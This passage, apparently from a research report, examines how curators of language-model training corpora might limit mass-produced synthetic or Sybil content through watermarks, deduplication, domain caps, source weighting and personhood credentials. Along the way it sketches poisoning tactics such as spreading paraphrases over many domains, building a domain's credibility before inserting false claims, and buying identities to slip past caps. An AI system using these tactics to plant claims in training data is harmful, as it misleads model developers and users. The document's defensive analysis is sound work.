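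If green tokens had a combined probability of 50% before the change, they have 88% after it. But the change makes little difference where the next word is nearly certain and happens to be red. Facts, quotations and computer code are therefore harder to mark than free-flowing prose.

To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Let T be the number of tokens tested, G the number that are green and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give:

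z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. If the text has 130, then z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. An unmarked text has roughly a one in 90,000 chance of scoring that high, so a crawl of two billion unmarked pages would yield about 22,000 false alarms. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would produce 20 million. A 40-token text with the same proportion of green tokens has a z-score of only 1.9, which about one in 35 unmarked texts of that length would reach by chance.

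*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a 30-round tournament. In a one-round version, the model draws two candidate tokens from its normal distribution, and a keyed function gives each a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher number wins, and ties are broken at random. Winning tokens therefore score 1 more often than chance, and a detector looks for the excess. The average score rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if the candidates always differ. If one token has a 90% probability and another has 10%, the candidates differ only 18% of the time and the average is 0.545. Each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys, so the watermark need not make the writing worse.

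Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in its Gemini chatbot since 2024 and has released the code. In a live trial of nearly 20 million responses, users rated answers with and without the watermark about equally. This is good evidence that a company can watermark text at scale without making users less satisfied. Rewriting the text can weaken this watermark, as it can others.

### Who marks text, and who has to

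A watermark test can detect text only from generators whose developers add watermarks. If those generators produced half the AI text on the web and the test caught 90% of their output, a filter would remove 45% of all AI text. The remaining AI text would not be a random sample, because an operator who wanted their text to stay in training corpora could choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machines can also skip the watermarking step. An unmarked page may therefore be written by a human or come from any generator outside the scheme.

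Curators also need access to each developer's watermark test. A company can search a crawl for its own watermark, which would help it avoid training on its own model's output. To find a competitor's watermark, it needs the competitor to share a key or run a testing service, and sharing keys widely makes watermarks easier to forge.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable, as far as technically feasible. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Under a provisional deal between the Parliament and member states in May 2026, systems already on the market by August have until 2 December to comply, so there has been little time to see how well the requirement works. The Act exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially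 change what the user supplied.

In December 2025, the European Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice to explain how to comply, and it planned to finish the code around the middle of 2026. According to the draft, no single technique is enough, so providers should combine several, such as watermarks and signed records of origin. That combination suits images better than text, because any record attached to a paragraph is lost when someone copies the paragraph into a web page.

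Article 50 places weaker duties on publishers. They must disclose when they use AI to write about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. An operator like AutoBait could argue that recipes and lifestyle tips are not matters of public interest. The duty to mark the text on its pages would fall only on the company that supplied the generator.

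### Scoring a whole corpus

Curators might not need to classify every page if they could tell which parts of a corpus had the most synthetic text. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for whole collections of documents, based on three measurements: vocabulary variety, how quickly phrase frequencies fall off towards the rare end, and how much three small language models differ in the average loss they assign to the same document. Generated text tends to have a narrower vocabulary and fewer rare phrases, and the models' losses on it tend to differ less.

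The score is the distance between a collection's measurements, f, and the average for clean text, μ:

score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

The matrix Σ describes how much each measurement varies in clean text and how much the measurements vary together, so that the score doesn't count related measurements twice. If the three measurements were uncorrelated, a collection that was three standard deviations from average on one, four on another and average on the third would score √(9 + 16) = 5.

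In a small test, Myakala and colleagues' score ranked collections by their synthetic share with a rank correlation of 0.93, but vocabulary alone did slightly better at 0.97. The contamination consisted of repetitive handwritten sentences, which are easy to spot from their vocabulary. Fluent text from a modern chatbot would be a harder and more relevant test. Myakala and colleagues have not yet compared their method with Binoculars or similar detectors.

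Repetitive human text can trigger false alarms. In one test, a cut-off set by a simple calibration to flag 5% of clean collections flagged 21% of the clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples. Setting the cut-off by repeatedly sampling from a separate pool of clean documents brought the rate to between 4% and 7% for every subject. Most of these samples came from templates, so the rates may differ for real contracts or medical notes.

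Their most useful result for curators is that pruning didn't improve the model's recall of facts, and heavy pruning reduced it. They mixed documents containing eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% synthetic, split it into 37 parts, and removed the parts with the highest scores before fine-tuning a small model. Without pruning, the model recalled all eight facts in one version of the experiment and seven in the other. Removing up to 60% of the parts made no difference. Removing 75% cut recall to six and five facts, respectively, because the filter was by then deleting the documents that contained them. Pruning could not help in this experiment because contamination had done no measurable harm.

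The experiment is tiny, but the risk applies at any scale. A curator who doesn't know the true share of synthetic text can't know when to stop removing documents, and the last ones removed may be the only ones on their subject. Myakala and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade the score, so they do not offer it as a defence against an attacker.

### Machine authorship and separate parties

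Detection could still make a Sybil attack more expensive. If a filter catches 90% of an operator's pages, the operator has to produce ten for each one that gets through. At AutoBait's upper figure of $2.25 per page, each page that gets through would cost $22.50. This would partly restore the rough resource test that writing used to provide.

Detectors and watermarks are designed to establish whether a machine wrote a text, while a Sybil defence has to determine how many independent parties produced a set of texts. Machine-written texts can come from many independent parties, and a single party can write many texts without a machine.

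| | One operator with many domains | Many separate authors |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | AutoBait | Small businesses using a chatbot |
| Human-written | The Pravda network's copied articles | Most of the web before 2022 |

A perfect detector would flag all AI-generated text (the top row), while a Sybil defence should limit text that one actor publishes under many identities (the left-hand column). The detector would label a Pravda article human-written if a person wrote the original. For AI-generated pages, a watermark would at most show that two pages came from the same company's model.

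## Weighting documents by source, date and duplication

A curator can limit a page's weight without knowing who wrote it or whether a machine did. A crawl already holds each page's text, domain and capture date. Rules based on these facts can greatly reduce the influence of a network like AutoBait, though an operator can get around most of them by buying more of whatever the rule counts.

### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

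Exact deduplication runs every document through a hash function and keeps one document per result. One changed comma produces a different result, so this method catches only perfect copies. Near-duplicate methods compare the short runs of words or characters that documents have in common. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity:

similarity = runs found in both documents / runs found in either

The sentences "The factory closed after inspectors found lead in the water" and "Inspectors discovered lead in the water, so the plant shut down" report the same event but share few runs of three words. The first contains eight such runs and the second contains nine. Only "lead in the" and "in the water" appear in both, which leaves 15 distinct runs and a similarity of 2/15, or 0.13.

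Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long, so most developers use a shortcut called MinHash. It hashes every run in a document and keeps the lowest value. The chance that two documents have the same lowest value equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature that is quick to compare. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, used 112 values, split into 14 bands of eight. Their program compares two documents only if all eight values match in at least one band. For documents with similarity s, the chance of this is

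1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that MinHash selects a pair of documents as possible duplicates is 92% at a similarity of 0.8, 5% at 0.5 and about one in 700,000 at 0.13. The program then treats selected pairs with an estimated similarity above 0.8 as duplicates. Paraphrases therefore pass both exact and near-duplicate checks, and lowering the threshold helps only a little. *DecomposeRL* (2026) reports that MinHash missed paraphrased claims even at a threshold of 0.7. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows MinHash with a count of the edits needed to turn one document into the other, which removes false matches but can't find pairs that MinHash missed.

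MinHash flags far more duplicates than exact matching. Of 13,197 messages users had sent to a chatbot, exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates and MinHash flagged 31.32%, according to *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

Semantic deduplication compares documents by meaning. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes one such method, SemDeDup, which uses a small model to convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SemDeDup then groups documents with similar numbers and deletes those too close to another in their group. Together with MinHash, SemDeDup removed about 80% of a collection of web pages on manufacturing.

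Deleting documents that a model rates as similar could catch an operator's paraphrases, but it also deletes pages that merely resemble each other. Technical pages on one subject, for example, get high similarity ratings because they share so much vocabulary. *CuraWeb* reports that 37.5% of the pairs its model rated most similar were not duplicates when checked. Its pipeline therefore stopped deleting documents on the basis of one match. A match in the top similarity range scores 8 points and a document needs about 10 to be removed, so removal takes at least two matches. This cut the error rate to 28%. Two hundred paraphrases of one article would match one another often enough to reach the threshold easily, but 200 honest reports of the same earthquake might reach it too.

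The method did find mass-published pages that MinHash had missed. Some clusters held hundreds of thousands of pages built from a single template, such as salary calculators for different states.

A curator might hope that a capable model would see through paraphrases without help. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, measured the direction in which each document pushes a model's parameters during training. In small models, a text and its translation pushed in directions no more alike than two unrelated English texts did. In more capable models they pushed in increasingly similar directions. For n documents with K distinct meanings, all equally common, the researchers derive

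effective number = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

where ρ measures how similar the pushes from two versions of one meaning are. With K = 1, this is the earlier formula for correlated estimates. At a ρ of 0.5, 200 paraphrases of one claim are worth only two independent documents.

When the effective number is low, the model learns little from the paraphrases beyond what it learned from the first few. Their effects still add up, however, and the better they align, the more strongly they move the model towards the claim. The formula therefore shows how much training a developer wastes on paraphrases, not how much they influence the model, so the curator still has to remove or down-weight them.

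Kazdan and colleagues also found that machine-written collections run out of distinct meanings at a smaller size. As a corpus grows, documents become more similar to their nearest neighbours, at first along a predictable curve and then much faster. In a corpus of machine-rewritten web pages, the faster rise began at about a tenth of the size it did in ordinary web text.

### Which copy survives, and how much it counts

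After finding a group of near-copies, a curator has to choose which one to keep. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, notes that Datatrove, a widely available tool, picks one at random by default. Suppose an operator copies an article to 200 domains and changes one sentence to say the opposite. All 201 pages look like near-duplicates, so the original has one chance in 201 of being kept. Deduplication reduces the operator's weight from 200 documents to about one, but on average the operator still supplies 99.5% of the corpus's text on that story. The Beam pipeline instead keeps the copy from the source with the higher priority, which protects the original only if the developers have ranked its site above those hosting the copies.

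Removing every duplicate also discards honest agreement, as we would expect from Conitzer's theorem on false-name-proof voting. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) cites studies in which too much deduplication made models worse, probably because how often a document appears on the web is some indication of its quality.

*FineWeb2* (2025) removed near-copies, recorded how many each surviving document had, and then applied its usual quality filters. In French and most other languages checked, the filters rejected an unusually large share of the documents that appeared only once and of those that appeared most often. They rejected the smallest share of documents with a moderate number of copies. The developers therefore repeated documents up to ten times in training, with the most repetitions for the copy counts that had the lowest rejection rates, and the resulting models improved.

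This brings back some of the reward for copying. Under an earlier scheme, which *FineWeb2* attributes to Tang and colleagues, a document with 101 to 1,000 copies counted eight times. A network that posted an article on 200 domains would get eight times the weight of an article on one site, rather than 200 times. Under the *FineWeb2* scheme, an operator could aim for whichever number of copies gave the most weight. *Fine PT-PT Web* limits the damage by treating very large groups as a sign of spam and capping their weight.

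*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how many copies to keep as an open question. It seems sensible to record the number of copies and decide later how many to keep. *Institutional Books* (2026), a corpus of scanned books, marks most duplicate paragraphs and leaves them in place. *K2-V2* (2025) removed near-copies across its whole corpus so that its developers could choose which documents to repeat.

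A curator can also judge a document by how many corpora contain it. Alrashed and Orabona combined several public corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi and kept the documents that appeared in at least two. They describe each corpus's filtering as a vote on quality. Copies within one corpus don't add votes, so a publisher gains nothing by posting an article 200 times. In Arabic, a model trained on the shared documents scored 0.161 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 0.154 for a model trained on the best single corpus.

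These voters are less independent than they look, because most of the corpora come from web crawls and may use similar filters. CulturaX includes mC4, the multilingual version of C4, which is also a voter. Some of the 9 billion Arabic tokens that CulturaX and C4 share must therefore be the same data counted twice. A page that passes the usual filters can get several votes even if nothing on it is true.

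### Caps on each domain

Deduplication by text fails if an operator's pages differ, but a cap on the number of documents from each domain still works. Suppose 1,000 human-written documents on a subject are spread evenly over 500 domains, and one operator has 9,000 documents on 30 domains. The table shows the effect of keeping at most two documents per domain.

| Rule | Producer's domains | Human documents kept | Producer's documents kept | Producer's share |
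|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 30 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Two per domain | 30 | 1,000 | 60 | 5.7% |
| Two per domain | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Two per domain | 3,030 | 1,000 | 6,060 | 86% |

The cap is very effective until the producer responds by registering more domains. If a domain costs $10 a year, the 470 extra domains needed for a 50% share would cost $4,700, and the 3,000 needed for 86% would cost $30,000. One year's registration may be enough, because a crawler needs to capture a page only once.

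So the cap makes a Sybil attack more expensive but doesn't stop it. Each new domain allows two more documents, which adds $5 to the cost of each document. At AutoBait's upper figure of $2.25 for writing a page, the total becomes $7.25. In the earlier voting example, where winning was worth $10,000 to a publisher, this would cut the lead that a safe rule must require from more than 2,200 pages to about 690.

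The cap also discards documents from honest publishers. If 400 of the human domains had one document each and the other 100 had six, a cap of two would discard 400 of the 1,000 human documents, and the producer's share with 30 domains would rise from 5.7% to 9.1%. Applied to a whole corpus, the same cap would keep only two Wikipedia articles. A softer rule could weight each domain by the square root of its number of documents, so that a site with 100 pages counted ten times as much as a site with one. In the original example, the producer would then have 42% of the total weight with 30 domains and 88% with 3,030.

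Applying the cap to each subject separately would probably be better. Wikipedia has millions of articles but few on any one company, so it would lose little, while a network that published hundreds of pages about one company would lose nearly all of them.

The curator must also decide what counts as a domain. Many hosting services give each customer a free subdomain, so a separate cap for each subdomain would let a producer create new identities for free. A single cap for the whole service would make thousands of unrelated people share two places. Evidence of common ownership would help more than any adjustment to the cap. If a shared advertising account showed that one producer ran all 3,030 domains, the curator could apply the cap to the group, and the producer's share would fall to 2/1,002, or 0.2%.

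### Text from before chatbots

A page that an archive captured before November 2022 almost certainly contains no chatbot text. The capture date is more reliable than the date on the page, which the publisher can set to anything. Old crawls are therefore the simplest source of human-written text, and printed books are another source.

In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, a company with a large book database, was offering to buy printed books in bulk for AI developers. According to TechSpot, ISBNdb promised on its sales page that books from before language models were "structurally guaranteed to be free of this contamination". Nine days after the first report, ISBNdb said that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that the page had been "a test of market interest", according to a later 404 Media report. The page shows what one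 vendor thought developers might pay for, but it is poor evidence of why any developer buys books.

AI developers do buy printed books. Sataua (2026) reports in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* that court records revealed Anthropic had bought millions, cut off their bindings and scanned them to train its models. According to PC Gamer, the company's internal documents suggest another motive, to keep its chatbot from sounding like "low quality internet speak". For 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, reporters hid a tracking device in an order from an anonymous buyer and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas where staff scan and destroy books. Amazon told City AM that it buys books to improve its products, but did not confirm that it trains AI on them.

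The most suggestive clue about motive is a list of 3,001 titles that a company called 2077AI emailed to a Dutch bookseller. Sataua reports that most were academic books from 2020 and 2021. Those years would suit a buyer who wanted the newest knowledge from before ChatGPT. But the company didn't state the books' purpose in its email or answer questions about it. No buyer seems to have said publicly that it wants old books because they contain no AI text.

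A strict date cut-off removes all recent knowledge along with the synthetic text, and the loss grows every year. A curator could instead give newer documents less weight. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 human documents on a subject, 400 from before ChatGPT's release and 600 from after it, plus 538 synthetic documents, all recent. Giving every recent document half weight reduces the synthetic share from 35% to 28%. The reduction is modest because recent human writing is discounted equally.

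Another option is to accept new pages only from domains that were already in the archive before 2022. This would exclude a network of newly registered sites, but it would also exclude every honest new site. It would also make lapsed domains more valuable, which AutoBait's operators were already using. An early date doesn't rule out false identities either, since people ran content farms long before they could use chatbots to write the content.

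### Whether models learn which sources to trust

All these rules require the curator to set the weights. A model might instead learn during training which sources are reliable. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested this with OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and wrote conflicting descriptions of each, one attributed to TechNews and the other to BusinessNews, both fictional news sources. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions that matched one of the two sources. The researchers varied how often these matched TechNews, then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the conflicting reports.

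| Share of unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews | How often the model repeated TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had learned something about the sources that it could apply to new cases. In 2023, Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied a closely related problem and also found that models learn to rely more on sources that have proved reliable. This could in principle weaken a Sybil attack, because an attacker can buy new domains cheaply but needs time to build a good record for them.

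The table also shows how an operator could exploit such trust. The model did not discount TechNews in proportion to its errors, and followed it 92% of the time when it was right three times out of four. A network could publish accurate sports results and weather reports for a year, and a model might then follow its occasional false claim over a less reliable rival's claim. The experiment was simple, with two sources that the text always named. The model only had to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

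A bigger difficulty is that a model can judge a web source's reliability only by comparing it with other pages, and an operator can write those too. Berglund and colleagues did not face this problem because they supplied the unattributed descriptions that determined which source was right.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each biography began by naming an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some of the people, further biographies in a neutral style backed one group's version. When this support was split evenly between the groups, the model showed almost no preference between them on the remaining people. As the split became more uneven, the model increasingly favored the version from the group with more support. An operator with enough pages could therefore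 publish a claim under one set of names and use another set to make the first look reliable.

Models also favor some kinds of text because of their earlier training. When Li and colleagues wrote the conflicting biographies in different styles, the model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version 64% of the time, and a higher probability than the social media version 61% of the time. It also favored correct spelling over poor spelling 60% of the time. In another family of models, the preference for newspaper style grew with model size.

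These preferences do nothing to limit the influence of generated text, because chatbots write formal, correctly spelled prose by default. The researchers used GPT-4 to produce their newspaper-style templates. The preferences can also change. When nine neutral biographies agreed with the novel-style version for every one that agreed with the newspaper-style version, the model came to favour the novel-style version.

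Web pages often don't name their source, so Gao and colleagues proposed in 2025 to put each page's web address before its text during training. The position may matter, because Li and colleagues found that the model formed distinct internal representations of the two groups of newspapers when the newspaper's name came at the start of a biography, but not at the end. A model predicts text from left to right, so a name at the end cannot affect how it learns the facts before it.

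An address identifies a domain, though, not its owner. If a producer spreads 9,000 pages over 3,030 domains, the model trains on about three pages from each, too few to learn much about any of them. It is unclear whether the model would discount pages from an unfamiliar address or simply ignore the address, and discounting them would also penalize a new local newspaper.

A model that can rank sources by reliability may still repeat claims from the unreliable ones. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave chatbots documents labelled with their sources and told them to disregard unreliable ones. When the only relevant document was fan fiction or an anonymous rant, every model tested repeated its claims more than 35% of the time, though all could rank the sources correctly when asked. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, and models that reason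 before answering did best. Performance fell when both documents were real news articles, perhaps because their styles were similar. A network that imitates news sites also removes this difference in style. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also read the documents in their prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence about training.

### Paying for data without rewarding copies

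If developers pay for training data, the payment rule can create its own incentive to use false names. A common proposal is to pay each seller its Shapley value, which is the average improvement its data brings when sellers are added to the market in every possible order. Suppose two sellers offer the same data, worth $1,000 to the developer. Whoever is added first brings the whole improvement, so each receives $500. If one of them sells the data under nine names, there appear to be ten sellers, each equally likely to be first, and that seller collects $900. This is the same 90% share that a producer gets in a corpus with no cap.

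Han and colleagues study payment rules under which a seller gains nothing from copies. The Banzhaf value has this property in the example. It considers every possible group of other sellers, gives each group equal weight, and pays a seller the average improvement from joining. Here only the empty group improves, so with m apparent sellers each one receives

$1,000 / 2^(m − 1)

Two sellers again get $500 each. If one of them uses two names, there appear to be three sellers and each gets $250, so the cheat still gets $500 in total. With three names the cheat's total falls to $375, and with nine it is less than $18.

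The honest seller also loses money, and faster than its rival. Its payment drops from $500 to $250 when the rival adds a second name, and to $125 when the rival adds a third. A seller could therefore use a second name to halve a competitor's income at no cost to itself. The payments also total less than the $1,000 the data is worth, and the developer keeps the difference.

A rule that pays for text according to how much it improves the model can deal with paraphrases, unlike a text comparison, because a paraphrase adds little. But measuring that improvement means training or estimating many versions of the model, and the developer needs a trustworthy test to score them. Payment rules also can't deter an operator who wants influence rather than money, because that operator would give the text away.

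## Verifying people and signing content

A cap on the text taken from each domain fails once an operator buys more domains, so a curator would do better to count something that is hard to buy in bulk, most obviously people. Douceur's result implies that counting people reliably requires an authority that certifies one identity per person, as an electoral registrar does. Governments and companies are now building such registers, but not for use with training corpora.

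### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The paper cites Douceur and is mainly about accounts on online services. Its examples of harm include a 2017 public consultation by the US Federal Communications Commission that received nearly 18 million comments from bots.

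The system works like this:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office or a company.
2. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and has not already had a credential from it. The check usually relies on something that happened offline. A passport can serve, because its holder had to go through in-person steps to get it.
3. The issuer grants the credential, and the person keeps it on a device such as a phone.
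4. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site that the person has a valid credential without showing the credential itself.
5. The site receives a pseudonym that works only there. If the same person tries to open a second account, the site sees the same pseudonym and can refuse.
6. The credential expires, or the holder has to confirm it from time to time, which makes theft and resale less useful.

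One way to create the pseudonyms is to store a secret random number in the credential and compute

pseudonym = hash(secret | name of the site)

A person then always has the same pseudonym on a given site, but two sites cannot match their records of that person. The issuer has to certify the secret without seeing it, because otherwise it could compute everyone's pseudonyms. Adler and colleagues require that nobody can trace a person's activity through the credential, even if the issuer and the sites pool their information.

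They also prefer several issuers to one, because a single issuer would have too much power over its users. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, so five issuers limit each person to five credentials. If honest people use one credential each, a system that tolerates one-third fake identities would then tolerate one dishonest person in 11, by the exact version of Douceur's formula.

The design assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline or forge advanced cryptography. Adler and colleagues thought it could do neither in 2024. Whether the second assumption holds depends on which algorithms an issuer uses, and issuers will need to recheck it as AI gets better at mathematics.

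### Counting people across many sites

The separate pseudonyms protect privacy and let each site limit its own accounts, but a curator who collects pages from all the sites cannot tell which accounts belong to the same person. An operator with a single credential could open one verified account on each of 10,000 forums, and to the curator these would look like 10,000 verified people. The attacker whom Graf and colleagues imagined, who posts comments on other people's websites, could do much the same while obeying every site's limit.

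To count people across the web, the curator would have to act as the "site" in the formula. Each author would put the same pseudonym, made for the corpus, on all their pages. Anyone who could read the pseudonyms could then link a doctor's medical articles to the same doctor's anonymous blog about addiction.

Giving each credential an allowance would reveal less about its holder. Adler and colleagues note that a service can count how often someone has used a credential for a purpose without learning whose it is. The service could then permit each person three accounts that nobody can link. Similarly, a curator could let each credential approve 20 pages a year, and would see only that each page fell within somebody's allowance. An operator would then need 500 credentials to add 10,000 pages to the corpus in a year. This application to training text is an inference from their design.

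### World ID and the European identity wallet

World ID is probably the best-known attempt to verify people in this way. Tools for Humanity develops it, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that applicants stand in front of a spherical device, the Orb, which photographs their face and irises to confirm that they are unique.

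Few people have done so. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) gives a total of nearly 18 million by April 2026, less than 2% of the one billion the company had planned to reach and about 0.2% of the world's population. Possible reasons include the need to visit an Orb in person and reluctance to hand over biometric data. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) adds that several countries have investigated or restricted the project. The company also pays people in its own cryptocurrency to have their eyes scanned, which may attract people who have no other use for the credential and might be willing to lend it out.

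In October 2026 the company made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but downloading it does not prove that a person is unique. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), only an Orb check leads to the Proof of Human credential. The app also offers Proof of Presence, based on a quick phone check, and Proof of Attributes, which confirms details such as age or nationality from government documents. A curator who accepted all three would lose much of the protection, since one person could probably pass a phone check under several names.

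World's partners so far include the dating app Tinder, the video service Zoom and the electronic signature service Docusign. Their users want to know who they are dating, meeting or signing a contract with. None of these uses marks articles on the open web, though TechSpot mentions the discussion site Reddit as a possible partner, which would come closer.

The European Union is taking a different approach, with a wallet app that stores official documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records. By law, member states must offer the wallet by 24 December 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In December, Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official responsible for the project, said in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) that practically no country would meet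 the deadline. The European Commission had not finished the certification requirements, which may be why he did not make an exception for the three early countries.

The wallet would reach people who will never see an Orb, and it builds on checks that governments already make. But it is mainly meant to let people identify themselves and confirm facts about themselves, while a personhood credential is meant to reveal only that the holder is a person. Digital rights groups quoted in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) warn that the privacy safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. The wallet will also be optional, so a curator could not assume that every European author had one.

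### Tying a person to a text

A digital signature can link a credential to a web page. Without such a link, even a perfect credential provides no information about the page. The author's software hashes the text and combines the result with a private key, a long number that only the author has. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. Extraction changes spacing and removes parts of the page, so a curator would have to check signatures before extracting the text.

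The best-developed standard of this kind, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), was made for media. Its signed record, called a manifest, can list the device or program that produced a file and any later edits, and a hash ties this information to the file's contents. A companion specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) lets people or organisations add a signed statement of who they are. Adler and colleagues mention Truepic, a smartphone app that uses the C2PA standard to show that a photo has not been altered since it was taken. Such records are less useful for articles because they are lost when someone copies the text.

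A signature also can't show that a statement is true. If a publisher signs the claim "a person wrote this page", a curator learns who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures don't limit the number of signers either, because anyone can create new keys for free. An operator with 200 domains could sign each site's pages with a different key, and the pages would look like the work of 200 careful publishers. Signatures help against a Sybil attack only if each key is tied to a credential that is hard to get.

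Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious scheme for text in *Towards an Agent-First Web*. They worry about what they call epistemic recursion, in which AI systems write pages based on other AI-written pages, and web content drifts away from anything a person has checked. Each page would carry a signed chain showing its sources, along with one of four levels of human supervision. Curators could use these records to favour closely supervised pages. They could also group pages that derive from the same source, which would supply some of the missing information about how documents are correlated.

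The chain would be most reliable for publishers who have no reason to cheat. An operator could claim the highest level of supervision for every page and omit the source that 200 paraphrases share. A curator who caught the operator could discount everything signed with the same key, but that threat would deter cheating only if a new key were hard to get.

### Systems that count contributors

Tournesol, a platform on which volunteers judge online videos, comes closer to the idea in practice. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) start from the view that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, since whoever controls the data can control the algorithm. Contributors compare two videos at a time, using a slider to show which should be recommended more widely or which is better on qualities such as reliability. A program then combines the comparisons into a score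 for each video, following the principle "one contributor, one unit force", as the regularised median does.

That principle is useless if one person can open 50 accounts, so in 2021 Tournesol trusted an email address only if its domain made mass registration unlikely. Staff kept the list of trusted domains by hand. It included a Swiss university (epfl.ch), the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders, which in effect decided who could get a trusted address. The list left out Gmail and personal domains. A personal domain was a risk even if its owner was honest, because a hacker could take it over and create accounts.

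Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that the check could not rule out fake accounts and that it excluded most potential contributors. They knew of no proof of personhood that was both reliable and usable on a large scale. To admit more people, they were designing a vouching system in which each account with a trusted address would get a limited amount of vouching power, and a newcomer would need to collect enough of it from others.

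Without the limit, a small group of accepted attackers could vouch for any number of fakes, by Douceur's Lemma 3. Suppose each trusted account could give away two units, a newcomer needed three, and newcomers got none of their own to give. Thirty dishonest accounts could then admit at most 20 fakes. Tournesol's data, however, are judgments about videos, and its contributors join a platform and agree to a check, unlike the people who write crawled web pages.

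Scientific data might be easier to cover, since researchers already publish under their own names. Graziani, Foncubierta and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery*, suggest marking what people produce instead of trying to mark everything that machines produce. They found that labelled synthetic data made up only 0.46% of the total on Hugging Face and 1.84% on Zenodo, two large repositories. The true shares are probably higher, because neither repository strictly enforces labels. Detection was not a good substitute, since their classifier for short scientific descriptions of molecules had a balanced accuracy of 65.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

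Under their proposal, people who upload data would link their account to an ORCID iD, an identifier that researchers use to connect their publications. Alternatively, a senior user would have to endorse newcomers, as on the preprint server arXiv. An ORCID iD alone is weak evidence, because researchers register for one themselves. The record attached to it is stronger evidence, because ten years of papers are much harder to fake than an account. Endorsement is another form of vouching, so one dishonest senior user could admit many fake users unless the repository limited endorsements.

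Graziani and colleagues estimate that marking about 40% of high-quality human data would be enough to keep models robust. If that is right, a register would not need to include everyone. But the estimate is rough. They extrapolate from two years of uploads to Hugging Face and predict performance from the logarithm of the human share, 1 − α. The underlying relationship has an R² of 0.59, so it accounts for 59% of the variation in the data. The estimate also relies on the same incomplete labels, and Graziani and colleagues acknowledge that people could pass off AI-generated data as their own.

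Neither example is a corpus for training a language model. The Olmo developers' pipeline for web pages does not check for credentials or signatures. It is unclear whether any developer has used either to weight training text, so the effect on a corpus has to be worked out theoretically.

### One person, one weight

Suppose 1,000 verified people have written about a subject, and a curator gives each of them the same total weight however many pages they published. An operator who controls k credentials then has a share of

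k / (1,000 + k)

The last column of the table assumes that the operator publishes only AI text and that 30% of the honest authors do the same.

| Credentials the operator controls | Operator's share | Synthetic share α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 30.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 30.7% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 65% |

The rule works very well against false identities. An operator with one credential has 0.1% of the weight whether it publishes ten pages or 9,000, and whether it uses one domain or 3,000. The rule also treats newspapers more fairly than a domain cap does, because each reporter who signs an article counts as a person.

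A credential does almost nothing to reduce the amount of AI text. If a fraction f of honest authors publish text from a chatbot, the synthetic share is already f without any Sybil operator, and no limit on identities can lower it. A credential limits how many identities one party has but can't show who or what chose the words. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a verified person could hand an account to an AI system or post misleading AI text, but they expect less damage because that person could not back up the post with hundreds of other accounts.

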